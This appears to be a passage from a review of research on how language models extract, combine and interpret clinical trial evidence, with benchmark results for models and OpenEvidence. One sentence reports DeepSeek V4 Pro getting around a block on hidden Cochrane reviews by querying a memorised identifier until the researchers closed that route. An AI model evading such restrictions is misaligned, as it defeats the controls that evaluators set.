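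A model that matches the experts in this sense disagrees with them no more than they disagree with each other. That is a reasonable standard for matters of judgement, but it does not show that the model would copy a hazard ratio correctly. The researchers also checked 75 free-text answers for specific errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing, while GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted information in seven answers and in one case misread a two-by-two table of counts, the kind a reader would use to calculate the hypothetical trial's risk ratio. Omissions were much more common. In 67 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something the experts had mentioned, but in 62 it added correct information that they had left out.

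A model's performance also depends on the mode in which the user runs it. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compared three modes of GPT-5. The standard and agent modes came close to human performance on simple details such as the total sample size, but not on quantitative results. The Deep Research mode, which writes long reports, extracted only 11% of the outcomes the researchers had specified.

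### Asking a table which trials qualify

Doctors and guideline writers can use a table of trials compiled by reviewers to answer questions such as which trials of a certain drug enrolled more than 500 patients. If they ask a language model, it has to identify the rows the question covers. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FD-SCoPE, in which a database selects the rows instead. Its table holds 159 records of trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours.

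FD-SCoPE splits a question into conditions, such as cancer type, drug and year, and matches each condition to the spelling used in the table. The language model then writes a database query that returns every row meeting the conditions. Some questions need information the table does not record, such as which protein a drug targets. For these, the model reads a few of the selected rows and writes a rule for deriving the answer, and a short program applies the rule to all the selected rows where possible. The user can inspect the query, the rows and the rule.

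Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested the system on 1,500 questions that needed such derived information. They compared it with simpler methods that used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. In two of these methods, the model itself picked the rows.

| How the rows were chosen | Relevant records found | Questions with exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|
| Database query (FD-SCoPE) | 99.3% | 84.3% |
| Model reads the whole table | 90.5% | 46.1% |
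| Model reads the 40 most similar rows | 87.6% | 44.0% |

When the model chose the rows, it missed about one relevant record in ten. The method limited to 40 rows inevitably missed some when more than 40 were relevant, so reading the whole table is the fairer comparison. In a further test on 304 questions, the researchers replaced only FD-SCoPE's query, letting the model choose the rows instead, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 66.8% to 37.8%. They ran this fairly small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a stronger one might miss fewer rows.

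About one in ten of the records the query returned also did not belong, but those are easier to catch. Suppose a question should return 20 trials of drugs that target the protein PD-1. If the answer wrongly labels the drug nivolumab as targeting PD-L1, a related protein, the drug's name is next to the label and a reader can look it up. If the answer lists only 18 trials, nothing in it shows that two are missing. To find them, the reader would have to go through the other 141 records, which is the work the question was meant to save.

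Omissions matter even more when the answer is a single number. Tan and D'Souza asked their models how many studies in a set had more than 100 participants. The count was right in only 20% of cases, although the sample sizes behind it had an F1 score of 0.66. One missed study is enough to make a count wrong, and a reader can't tell from the count which study was missed.

A query makes omissions easier to trace, because the reader can check a few conditions instead of every row. It can still leave out trials without any sign, for example when the question and the table use different names for a drug and the system fails to match them. In a separate test on questions about recorded information, a single typing error in a medical term lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 5.9 percentage points.

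FD-SCoPE answered all 140 tasks written to resemble clinicians' questions, such as looking up a fact about a named trial or counting the trials for a disease. The researchers generated the tasks from templates, and no clinician used the system. The tasks were also fairly easy, since the seven alternative methods got between 90.7% and 97.9% of them right.

FD-SCoPE matched the reference answer exactly on 58.9% of 1,500 harder questions about recorded information, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. An answer had to contain exactly the right trials and all the requested details, so omitting one column counted as a failure, just as listing the wrong trials did. Some failures may also be due to flaws in the benchmark. The researchers used a program to alter clinicians' queries and a language model to put the altered queries into words. If the wording did not match the altered query,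 a sensible answer was marked wrong.

FD-SCoPE can also turn an expert's corrections into rules and reuse them on later questions. The researchers simulated these corrections by giving it the reference answers to 299 of the questions that needed derived information, then tested it on the other 1,201. Its average F1 score for the derived values rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. For questions about dosing schedules, the score rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

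The score for one family of 17 questions, about anti-VEGF agents (drugs that block the growth of blood vessels), fell from 100% to 5.9%. The system had learned a rule from corrections to a neighbouring family of questions and applied it to these as well. It had validated its rules before storing them, but Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must also approve each one, because a rule that works for one family can be "confidently wrong" when applied to another.

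## Answers that require finding and combining studies

FD-SCoPE worked from a table that reviewers had already compiled. Most people who ask a chatbot whether a drug works have no such table, so a model with web search has to find the trials, read them and combine their results itself.

Suppose a second invented trial gives the same drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 150 treated patients and 165 controls have heart attacks. Its risk ratio is 0.91, compared with 0.71 in the first trial. The simple average, 0.81, is misleading because it gives the first trial's 400 patients as much weight as the second's 2,000. A common form of meta-analysis weights the logarithm of each ratio by one divided by its squared standard error. The logarithm is −0.336 in the first trial and −0.095 in the second, with standard errors of 0.217 and 0.104, so the larger trial gets about 81% of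 the weight. The combined ratio is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.04.

This calculation assumes that both trials estimate the same effect. Reviewers therefore first compare the trials' patients, doses and follow-up, and judge how much they can trust each trial.

A chatbot can make errors at several stages of finding and combining studies. It turns the question into search terms, and different terms may bring back different trials. It then opens only some of the results, so it may miss a larger trial. Liu, Jin and colleagues found that such omissions were common. The chatbot can also misread a study, give too much weight to a weak one, or cite a paper that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

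### The same studies, a different conclusion

The MedEvidence benchmark tests how well models read and weigh studies, but not how well they find them. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*) took 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies each finding was based on. The models saw the full text of a study if it was openly available and the abstract otherwise. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and the model had to choose one of five answers.

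| Correct answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment increases the outcome, or may increase it |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may reduce it |
| No difference | There was "no difference" or "no significant difference" |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data to analyse |

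DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Having the studies nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy, which was 32.4% when it answered from memory. Three clinicians who answered 20 questions each from the same material averaged 72%, taking about ten minutes per question. That is a small sample, but it suggests that the reviewers' conclusions are hard to reproduce in a short time, even for doctors.

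Both models are old, and the marking was strict. DeepSeek V3 was marked wrong on one question because it put the correct answer in bold. The kinds of question that models got wrong are therefore more informative than the exact scores.

Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. One question compared daily testing with home isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case. In the only trial, the ratio of symptomatic infection rates was 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. Cochrane's reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because the interval was wide and many test results were missing. None of the 24 models got this question right. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but answered "no difference", using the figure for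 symptomatic infections although the question covered all infections.

Some of the confusion between these two answers may come from the answer key. The annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", which can count an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect. Under that rule, the correct answer for the first invented trial would depend on whether its reviewers wrote "no significant difference" or stressed the wide interval.

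A question whose correct answer is "insufficient data" tests whether a model can detect that the supplied studies do not address the question. The annotators chose studies that tested the right treatment but measured a different outcome or used a different comparison group. A model that answers "lower" has applied a result to a question the investigators did not study.

No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study, so combining studies was not the only difficulty. All 24 models also got one such question wrong, which asked whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. In the trial, fatigue fell significantly in the treated group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works. The reviewers instead compared the improvements in the two groups directly and found no difference.

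DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. However, they used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study pointed to, so the 92% partly shows that the model agreed with itself. Two clinicians who checked a sample agreed with its labels 74% of the time. The 41% could also reflect failures of arithmetic rather than scepticism, because two small trials can each be inconclusive but show a clear effect when combined. Telling the models to grade the quality of each study did not solve the problem, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy by nearly 20 points.

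### Finding the review or doing the review

Two newer benchmarks also require the model to search. In both, the answer key comes from a Cochrane review, and the researchers compared how models performed when they could and could not find that review.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight models, all small enough to run on a laptop, on 65 questions written from 50 reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched two databases of medical papers and wrote structured answers. Another model graded each answer for the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, harms and citations. When the review behind a question was available, average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1, and the models missed the direction of the effect in 3 to 7% of attempts and the estimate or its interval in 13 to 17%. The most common fault, in 19 to 33%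 of attempts, was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence.

These scores mostly measure whether the models could find a review and report it. They retrieved the review in 83 to 87% of attempts, but on average only about 5% of the studies in its reference list. Gumus counted scores below 0.6 as failures. Of the answers that drew on the review, 2.3% failed, all because of citation penalties, compared with 29.8% of answers where the model had never retrieved the review. Questions with a hard-to-find review may be harder to answer, but the gap also appeared between repeated attempts at the same question. The comparison favours answers that used the review, because the review contains the reference answer.

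Gumus then hid all Cochrane reviews for 40 of the questions and limited the search to papers that existed when the reviewers did theirs. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the drop came from a limit on the number of steps, because 43 of the 160 attempts ended without an answer. The submitted answers averaged between 0.56 and 0.64, still far below the scores with the review. Gumus drafted the grading criteria alone, and no doctor had checked the grades by November 2026, so the comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than the absolute scores.

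Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a similar comparison on well-known commercial models. They used 268 Cochrane reviews too recent to be in the models' training data. A program split each answer into single facts and checked them against the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers. If the review supports six of an answer's ten facts and contradicts one, the answer's precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the answer also covers half of the reviewers' conclusions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.52.

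| Model | No search | Search | Search with the review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Search helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reach the review, but blocking the review removed almost all of that gain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse searching without the review than answering from memory. The block was hard to maintain. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around it by entering a review's memorised identifier into a database, until Jung and colleagues blocked that route too.

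Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 with the review hidden, although no model tested exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 in that condition. F1 here measures how closely an answer matches the points in the review, not the percentage of the answer that is correct. A true statement that the review does not mention lowers precision, and a correct but short answer has low recall. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as an answer, so a high score is possible, but only for a text that covers the same points as the review.

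Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 attempts. In 18, the model had mishandled evidence it had already found, for example by presenting very uncertain evidence as firm or by inventing an effect size that appeared in none of its sources. In 6, it had searched badly or chosen poor sources. With the review hidden, models can also understate the certainty of the evidence. In a sample of 17 failed answers from Gumus's test, 10 gave a lower certainty than the reviewers had, and only 2 overclaimed.

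Search therefore helps most when someone has already worked out the answer and the model only has to find and report it. This also fits the large gain from search in Epstein's test of Australian medical rules, where each answer was in a published document.

### Does access to more papers help?

Search tools often cannot open paywalled papers. Redpine, a Swedish company, offers models access to more than 20 million articles, many from subscription journals. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) tests whether this access improves answers. Both authors work for Redpine, so they have an interest in the result.

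Claude Opus 5 wrote 179 clinical questions, each based on one paper and paired with two to four claims that a good answer must state. Three experts with doctorates reviewed the questions. Claude Opus 5 then answered every question twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and Redpine, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

| Result | Web search | Web search and Redpine |
|---|---|---|
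| Required claims stated | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Required claims contradicted | 6.9% | 3.8% |

Even a strong model with web search thus left about 23% of the required claims unmentioned and contradicted another 7%.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Dorm and Vesterbacka chose the papers by searching Redpine's own collection, so the product always contained the source of the answer and its search had already found that source once. The collection may not contain the answer to a doctor's question, or the search may not find it. Experts who graded a sample of the answers also favoured Redpine, but the estimated gain for the full set was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts often disagreed about whether an answer stated a claim, and they agreed less than Dorm and Vesterbacka had required in advance to declare the automatic grader adequate.

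The gain from adding Redpine was larger for paywalled papers (14.6 points) than for open ones (6.7 points), but the difference may not be due to access. The version with web search alone included 70.3% of the claims from paywalled papers and 70.1% of those from open ones, so the paywall did not noticeably lower its score, perhaps because abstracts or other papers contained the same findings. The gain was larger because the version with Redpine did better on paywalled papers than on open ones, which may reflect other differences between the two sets of questions.

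On an older public test with 208 biomedical claims to confirm or reject, Redpine made little difference compared with web search. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 87.6% of the time without search, 93.1% with web search and 94.4% with Redpine. Search improves accuracy on simple claims like these, but it can't add much when a model already answers most of them correctly without it.

### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a search-based medical chatbot. The company says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jung and colleagues put their 268 questions to OpenEvidence and two Google products, without hiding the reviews.

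| Tool | F1 | Answers that contradict the review at least once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59% |

A single wrong detail in a paragraph makes an answer count as contradictory, so these percentages do not mean that half the answers reached the wrong overall conclusion. The grading is also imprecise. Two doctors judging whether the review supported or contradicted a fact agreed 69% of the time, and the automatic grader agreed with them about as often. Jung and colleagues blame poor synthesis rather than missing information because the reviews were available online. But a tool can fail to find an available review, as Gumus's models did in about one in seven attempts.

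Doctors who judge the answers as a whole are more positive. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. They gave lower ratings for comprehensiveness (73%), which fits Jung and colleagues' finding that OpenEvidence covered only about half of the reviewers' conclusions. The clinicians also co-wrote the study, and they rated the answers by their own judgement rather than against a fixed answer key. An answer can match a doctor's general knowledge of a common condition and still misstate the size or certainty of an effect.

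The University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that pharmacist Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. In an answer about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, adds that the team examined how accurately OpenEvidence summarises its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. These cases show that a search-based tool can recommend a wrong dose that could harm a patient, but not how often such errors occur.

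### Real papers that do not support the sentence

Early chatbots were known for inventing references, and GPT-4.1 still did so in Niimi's test when it answered from memory. Search has largely removed this problem. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 questions. They found no confirmed cases of invented papers, but they did find attribution errors in three abstracts. In Gumus's test with the review available, only 8 of 780 attempts cited a paper that the model had not retrieved.

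A cited paper can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it, and Lotan and colleagues did not check for support. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations, lists interpretation errors despite accurate citations as one of OpenEvidence's limitations. In the miscarriage answer, for example, the research was real but did not apply.

Even a small mismatch between an answer and its cited source can matter. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who opened the source would have to notice the type of device to catch the error. In another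 answer, the model wrote the opposite of its source's conclusion.

It is difficult to measure how often models cite irrelevant sources as evidence because graders disagree about what counts as support. Gumus had three models judge the same 169 answers for this fault. The first flagged 1% of the answers, the second 43% and the third 5%. Much of the disagreement may be about papers that are related to the question but don't directly answer it, such as a trial of the same drug in different patients. The choice of grader also affected the ranking of the tested models. With the review available, the first grader's scores clearly separated no pair of models, while the second's separated three pairs. When Gumus left out the penalty for irrelevant sources, neither grader's scores clearly separated any pair.

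## Reading statistical significance and strength of evidence

An answer can cite the right paper and copy its figures correctly but still draw a conclusion that the figures do not support. For example, a chatbot might give a trial's risk ratio and confidence interval correctly but conclude that the drug prevents heart attacks, even though the trial did not establish this. The model sometimes introduces this kind of error itself and sometimes repeats it from the paper.

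### Spin

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that spin appears in about 60% of abstracts of trials that found no significant effect. To test whether spin misleads language models, they used 30 abstracts of cancer trials, none of which had found a significant effect on a primary outcome. Other researchers had already rewritten each abstract to remove the spin, keeping the length about the same. Both versions used the names "treatment A" and "comparator B", so that models could not rely on information about the drugs from their training.

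One of the trials compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse, which compares how quickly this happened in the two groups, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Both versions of the abstract gave these figures, but the original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, and the neutral version that it was "not more effective".

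Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for the spun version. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, ratings by clinicians and cancer researchers were only 0.71 points higher. Every model's ratings shifted more than the experts' did, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was right 97% of the time when asked directly whether an abstract contained spin. The models detected spin with an average accuracy of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, but they did not apply that ability when judging the treatment.

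| What the model received | Extra benefit seen in the spun version (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 |
| The abstract and the model's own earlier verdict on whether it contained spin | 2.59 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to check for spin first, then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

Asking for both steps in one prompt therefore removed about two thirds of the effect, but the remaining shift was larger than the experts'.

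The wording may not explain the whole shift, because the two versions did not always report the same figures. In a trial about detecting precancerous changes of the cervix, the spun passage reported a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal tests, while the neutral passage reported the non-significant result for all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 after the spun passage and 3 after the neutral one. Some of that gap is a reasonable response to the different figures, although someone who reads only the spun abstract would be misled in the same way.

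Spin also carries over when models simplify abstracts. The 22 models rewrote the abstracts at a fifth-grade reading level, and two models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. When the summary came from a spun abstract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher and GPT-4o Mini's were 3.59 points higher. No patients rated the summaries, so the effect on people is unknown.

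Models do better when the question is narrower. Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint (primary outcome). The best model, o1, was right for 97% of the trials when it had the title and abstract, and for 92% with only the abstract's conclusions.

The study looked for spin by comparing o1's answers from the conclusions alone with its answers from the full abstract. o1 classified ten failed trials correctly from the full abstract but as successes from the conclusions alone. In six of the ten, the conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint. Another reported an improvement only in a subgroup, and another listed several outcomes without identifying the primary one. The last two stated clearly which treatment had done better, but it was the control,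 which o1 probably mistook for the new treatment. A change of answer is therefore a reason to read the abstract more closely, but not proof of spin. Of ten other failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the start, seven reported the failure plainly in their conclusions.

The two studies used different models and trials, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the primary result determines whether a trial met its endpoint, while the abstract's tone can more easily influence the answer to a question about benefit. All the trials in Windisch's study also had only two groups and one primary endpoint, which makes the question easier than it would be for many other trials.

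### Results on either side of 0.05

A yes-or-no question about significance can put two nearly identical results into opposite categories. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models exaggerate this distinction. They gave 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude summaries of hypothetical experiments, varying the p-value while keeping the other results the same. The most informative comparisons were between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 and between 0.099 and 0.101, because 0.05 and 0.10 are common significance thresholds. Each model answered each version of a question 100 times.

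One experiment gave the models the results of a study in which 52% of patients recovered with Drug A and 44% with Drug B. The models had to choose whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover if given Drug A instead of Drug B, or whether the study could not determine this. All the ChatGPT and Gemini versions, and most of the Claude versions, chose "more likely" much more often when the p-value was 0.049 than when it was 0.051.

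That jump is an error because the evidence barely changes. If there is no prior reason to favour either drug, the probability that Drug A is better is about 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% for p = 0.049 and 97.45% for p = 0.051. A cautious reader could defend answering "cannot be determined" in both cases, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points does not justify switching answers. A regulator may need a fixed cut-off for approving drugs, but the question here was which drug was more likely to help. The same error would lead a model to report that two trials conflict when both found the same benefit, one with p just below 0.05 and the other just above.

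The answer to another question did not depend on the p-value. Terminal cancer patients in one group had lived 8.2 months on average and those in the other 7.5 months, and the models had to choose the statement that correctly described the two averages. Most models did well when each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". When McShane and colleagues removed those words, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different in 1,566 of 3,000 attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770. This is an extreme form of treating "no significant difference" as "no effect", since the question gave two different averages.

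McShane and colleagues also tried adding the American Statistical Association's advice on p-values to the prompt, including the principle that conclusions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The answers did not improve, and in some cases they got worse. The researchers suggest that the advice may have drawn more attention to the threshold. Several models did better when asked which drug they would recommend, so the error depends on the question as well as the model.

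Most of these tests date from 2024, and the models are now old. The newest model tested, o3-mini, reasons step by step before answering, but its predictions and recommendations still changed sharply at a p-value of 0.05. Applied researchers had made the same error on the same questions in earlier studies.

### An impossible confidence interval

A model can also accept a statistic that cannot be right. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), *Trust, but Don't Verify*, an analyst reports that a company has kept 75% of its customers, from data on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. Anyone can check that interval with a short calculation. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the proportion and n the number of accounts:

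√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

Six models, given only the claim and told to check the statistics, identified this specific flaw in 95 to 100% of attempts. They also criticised valid claims, so a user could not conclude from a model's criticism alone that a claim was flawed.

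Pradhan and Goley then put the claim into a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked the model for its own best estimate. In one run, where the analyst reported 49% with an equally narrow interval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning but still decided to give the analyst's work "significant weight". Among the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read, only 12 to 29% of the reasoning texts for this scenario questioned the interval, and about half or more of those still endorsed the analyst.

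The researchers measured the analyst's influence by comparing how far the model's estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure. A share of 25% would mean that the analyst had as much influence as each of the other sources.

| Model | Method described, no interval | Valid interval added | Impossible interval added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
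| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

In this scenario, the first three models trusted the analyst only slightly more, or no more, with the impossible interval than with no interval, while the other three trusted the analyst much more. None of the six trusted the analyst less, although an impossible statistic is a reason to doubt the rest of the analysis.

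The models did worse in two other scenarios with less obvious flaws. One was a marketing experiment that showed advertisements in seven of 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions from 14, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the possible ones cannot produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. Even when they saw this claim alone, the models identified the flaw in at most 23% of attempts. Across all three scenarios combined, when the analyst disagreed with every other source, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

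A checklist that named the exact statistical checks helped some models. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with an index that is 0 when the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 when it matches the analyst's. The checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's index from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, which the researchers call "blanket skepticism". The larger drop for impossible statistics suggests that Opus could partly tell the two kinds apart, but a user would still lose some of the benefit of sound evidence. The checklist made Qwen 32B worse by increasing the influence of both kinds of statistics.

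These scenarios came from business and public health, not clinical trials, but the same failure could seriously distort a meta-analysis. Study weights are usually inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so a study whose interval is 58 times too narrow would get more than 3,000 times its proper weight and would practically determine the combined result.

### How the question is worded

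The user's wording can also affect the conclusion. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the spin experiment, tested eight models on questions about treatments, giving them abstracts of the relevant trials. Each pair of questions used the same abstracts but opposite wording, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then classified each answer as reporting that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect.

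Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers also asked the positive version of each question twice. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 76.2% of cases, which means that repeating a question changed the conclusion nearly a quarter of the time. Some of those changes may be mistakes by the model that classified the answers. Agreement fell to 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative, so wording had a real but modest effect.

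The effect was larger in conversations. Over four messages, the user asked how effective or ineffective a treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience, asked for confirmation and thanked the model for its supposed recommendation. Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations were positive and 70.7% when one was negative. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference.

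Some of the pairs were not true opposites. "Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y?" and the same question with "harmful" require different evidence, so different answers could both be correct. However, the effect was largest for questions about effectiveness, where both wordings require the same evidence. Yun and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so the results do not show which wording gave the better answer.

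### How strong the evidence is

Readers need to know both a result's direction and how much confidence the studies justify. The answers in Gumus's test often got the level of confidence wrong, possibly because models encode the strength of the evidence but don't convey it in their answers.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for a signal of evidence strength inside 22 open-weight models. The study used about 20,600 clinical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. As a model reads a claim, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from these activations and separately asked the model to state the grade.

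In the typical model, the classifier was right for 47% of the claims, compared with 22% for the stated grades and 25% for random guessing. But always choosing "low" would have scored 48.5%, because nearly half of the test claims had that grade. The classifier's scores also rose with the true grade (a correlation of about 0.34), which is better evidence of a signal than its accuracy. The stated grades had almost no relationship with the true grade (−0.03).

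Even so, the signal probably reflects which words and sources tend to go with which grades, rather than an understanding of the evidence. A classifier using only the words and letter sequences in each claim predicted the grades better than the one using the activations. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance.

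The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage. The classifier was trained on more than 14,000 graded examples, while the models were given at most eight. They graded short claims without access to the studies, and most of the grades they were tested against came from ranking trials by an automatic score for risk of bias. A single sentence would not show that a trial was in the bottom group. The results are a good reason to distrust a grade that one of these models gives from a claim alone, but they do not show how well it would grade the evidence if given the paper.

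### Claims that grow stronger or wider

A model that has only a paper's abstract may miss the authors' doubts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate the strength of each article's main claim from 1 to 10 in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The sample covered eight journals from one publisher, with 193 to 2,955 articles each. In six of the journals, including the health journal, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

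A model given only abstracts could therefore receive a result without the caution expressed in the discussion. Thelwall did not test this directly, because the model had the whole article when it rated all three sections and did not have to answer questions from the abstract alone.

Models can also widen a claim while summarising it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes, which the invented trial can illustrate:

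| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From specific people to a whole category | "Of the treated patients, 15% had a heart attack, compared with 21% of controls." | "Patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks." |
| From past to present | "The drug lowered the risk." | "The drug lowers the risk." |
| From a finding to advice | "Treated patients had fewer heart attacks." | "Doctors should prescribe the drug." |

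Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad claim. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one after a simple request, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Results varied widely between models, and summaries from the three Claude versions did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

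The researchers also compared the models' summaries with those that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad claims, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which is larger than the ratio of the percentages. For ChatGPT-4o and the medical abstracts, an increase from 20% to 65% multiplies the odds by 7.4 but the frequency by only 3.25. The comparison with experts included only GPT models and DeepSeek, so it does not apply to Claude.

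A broad claim such as "the drug lowers the risk" may be a fair summary of a large, sound trial, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each claim. But a user who asks for a summary of one paper should be able to learn what that paper claimed. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently.

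In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to exaggerate from their training texts. Another possible cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Several newer models did worse than older ones in the study, but its last tests were in March 2025, so its exaggeration rates may not hold for current models.

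### Uncertainties that regulators recorded

Drug regulators' most common doubts also include whether a result applies to people outside the trial. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, its reviewers record what the trials left uncertain. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, collected 38 such uncertainties about ten recently approved cancer drugs. For nine of the drugs, the reviewers questioned how widely the results applied. Other common concerns were bias in measuring the outcome and trials with no comparison group.

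The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked, then whether anything about that was uncertain.

| Model | Uncertainties mentioned when asked how well the drug works | When asked about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 of 38 | 5 of 38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
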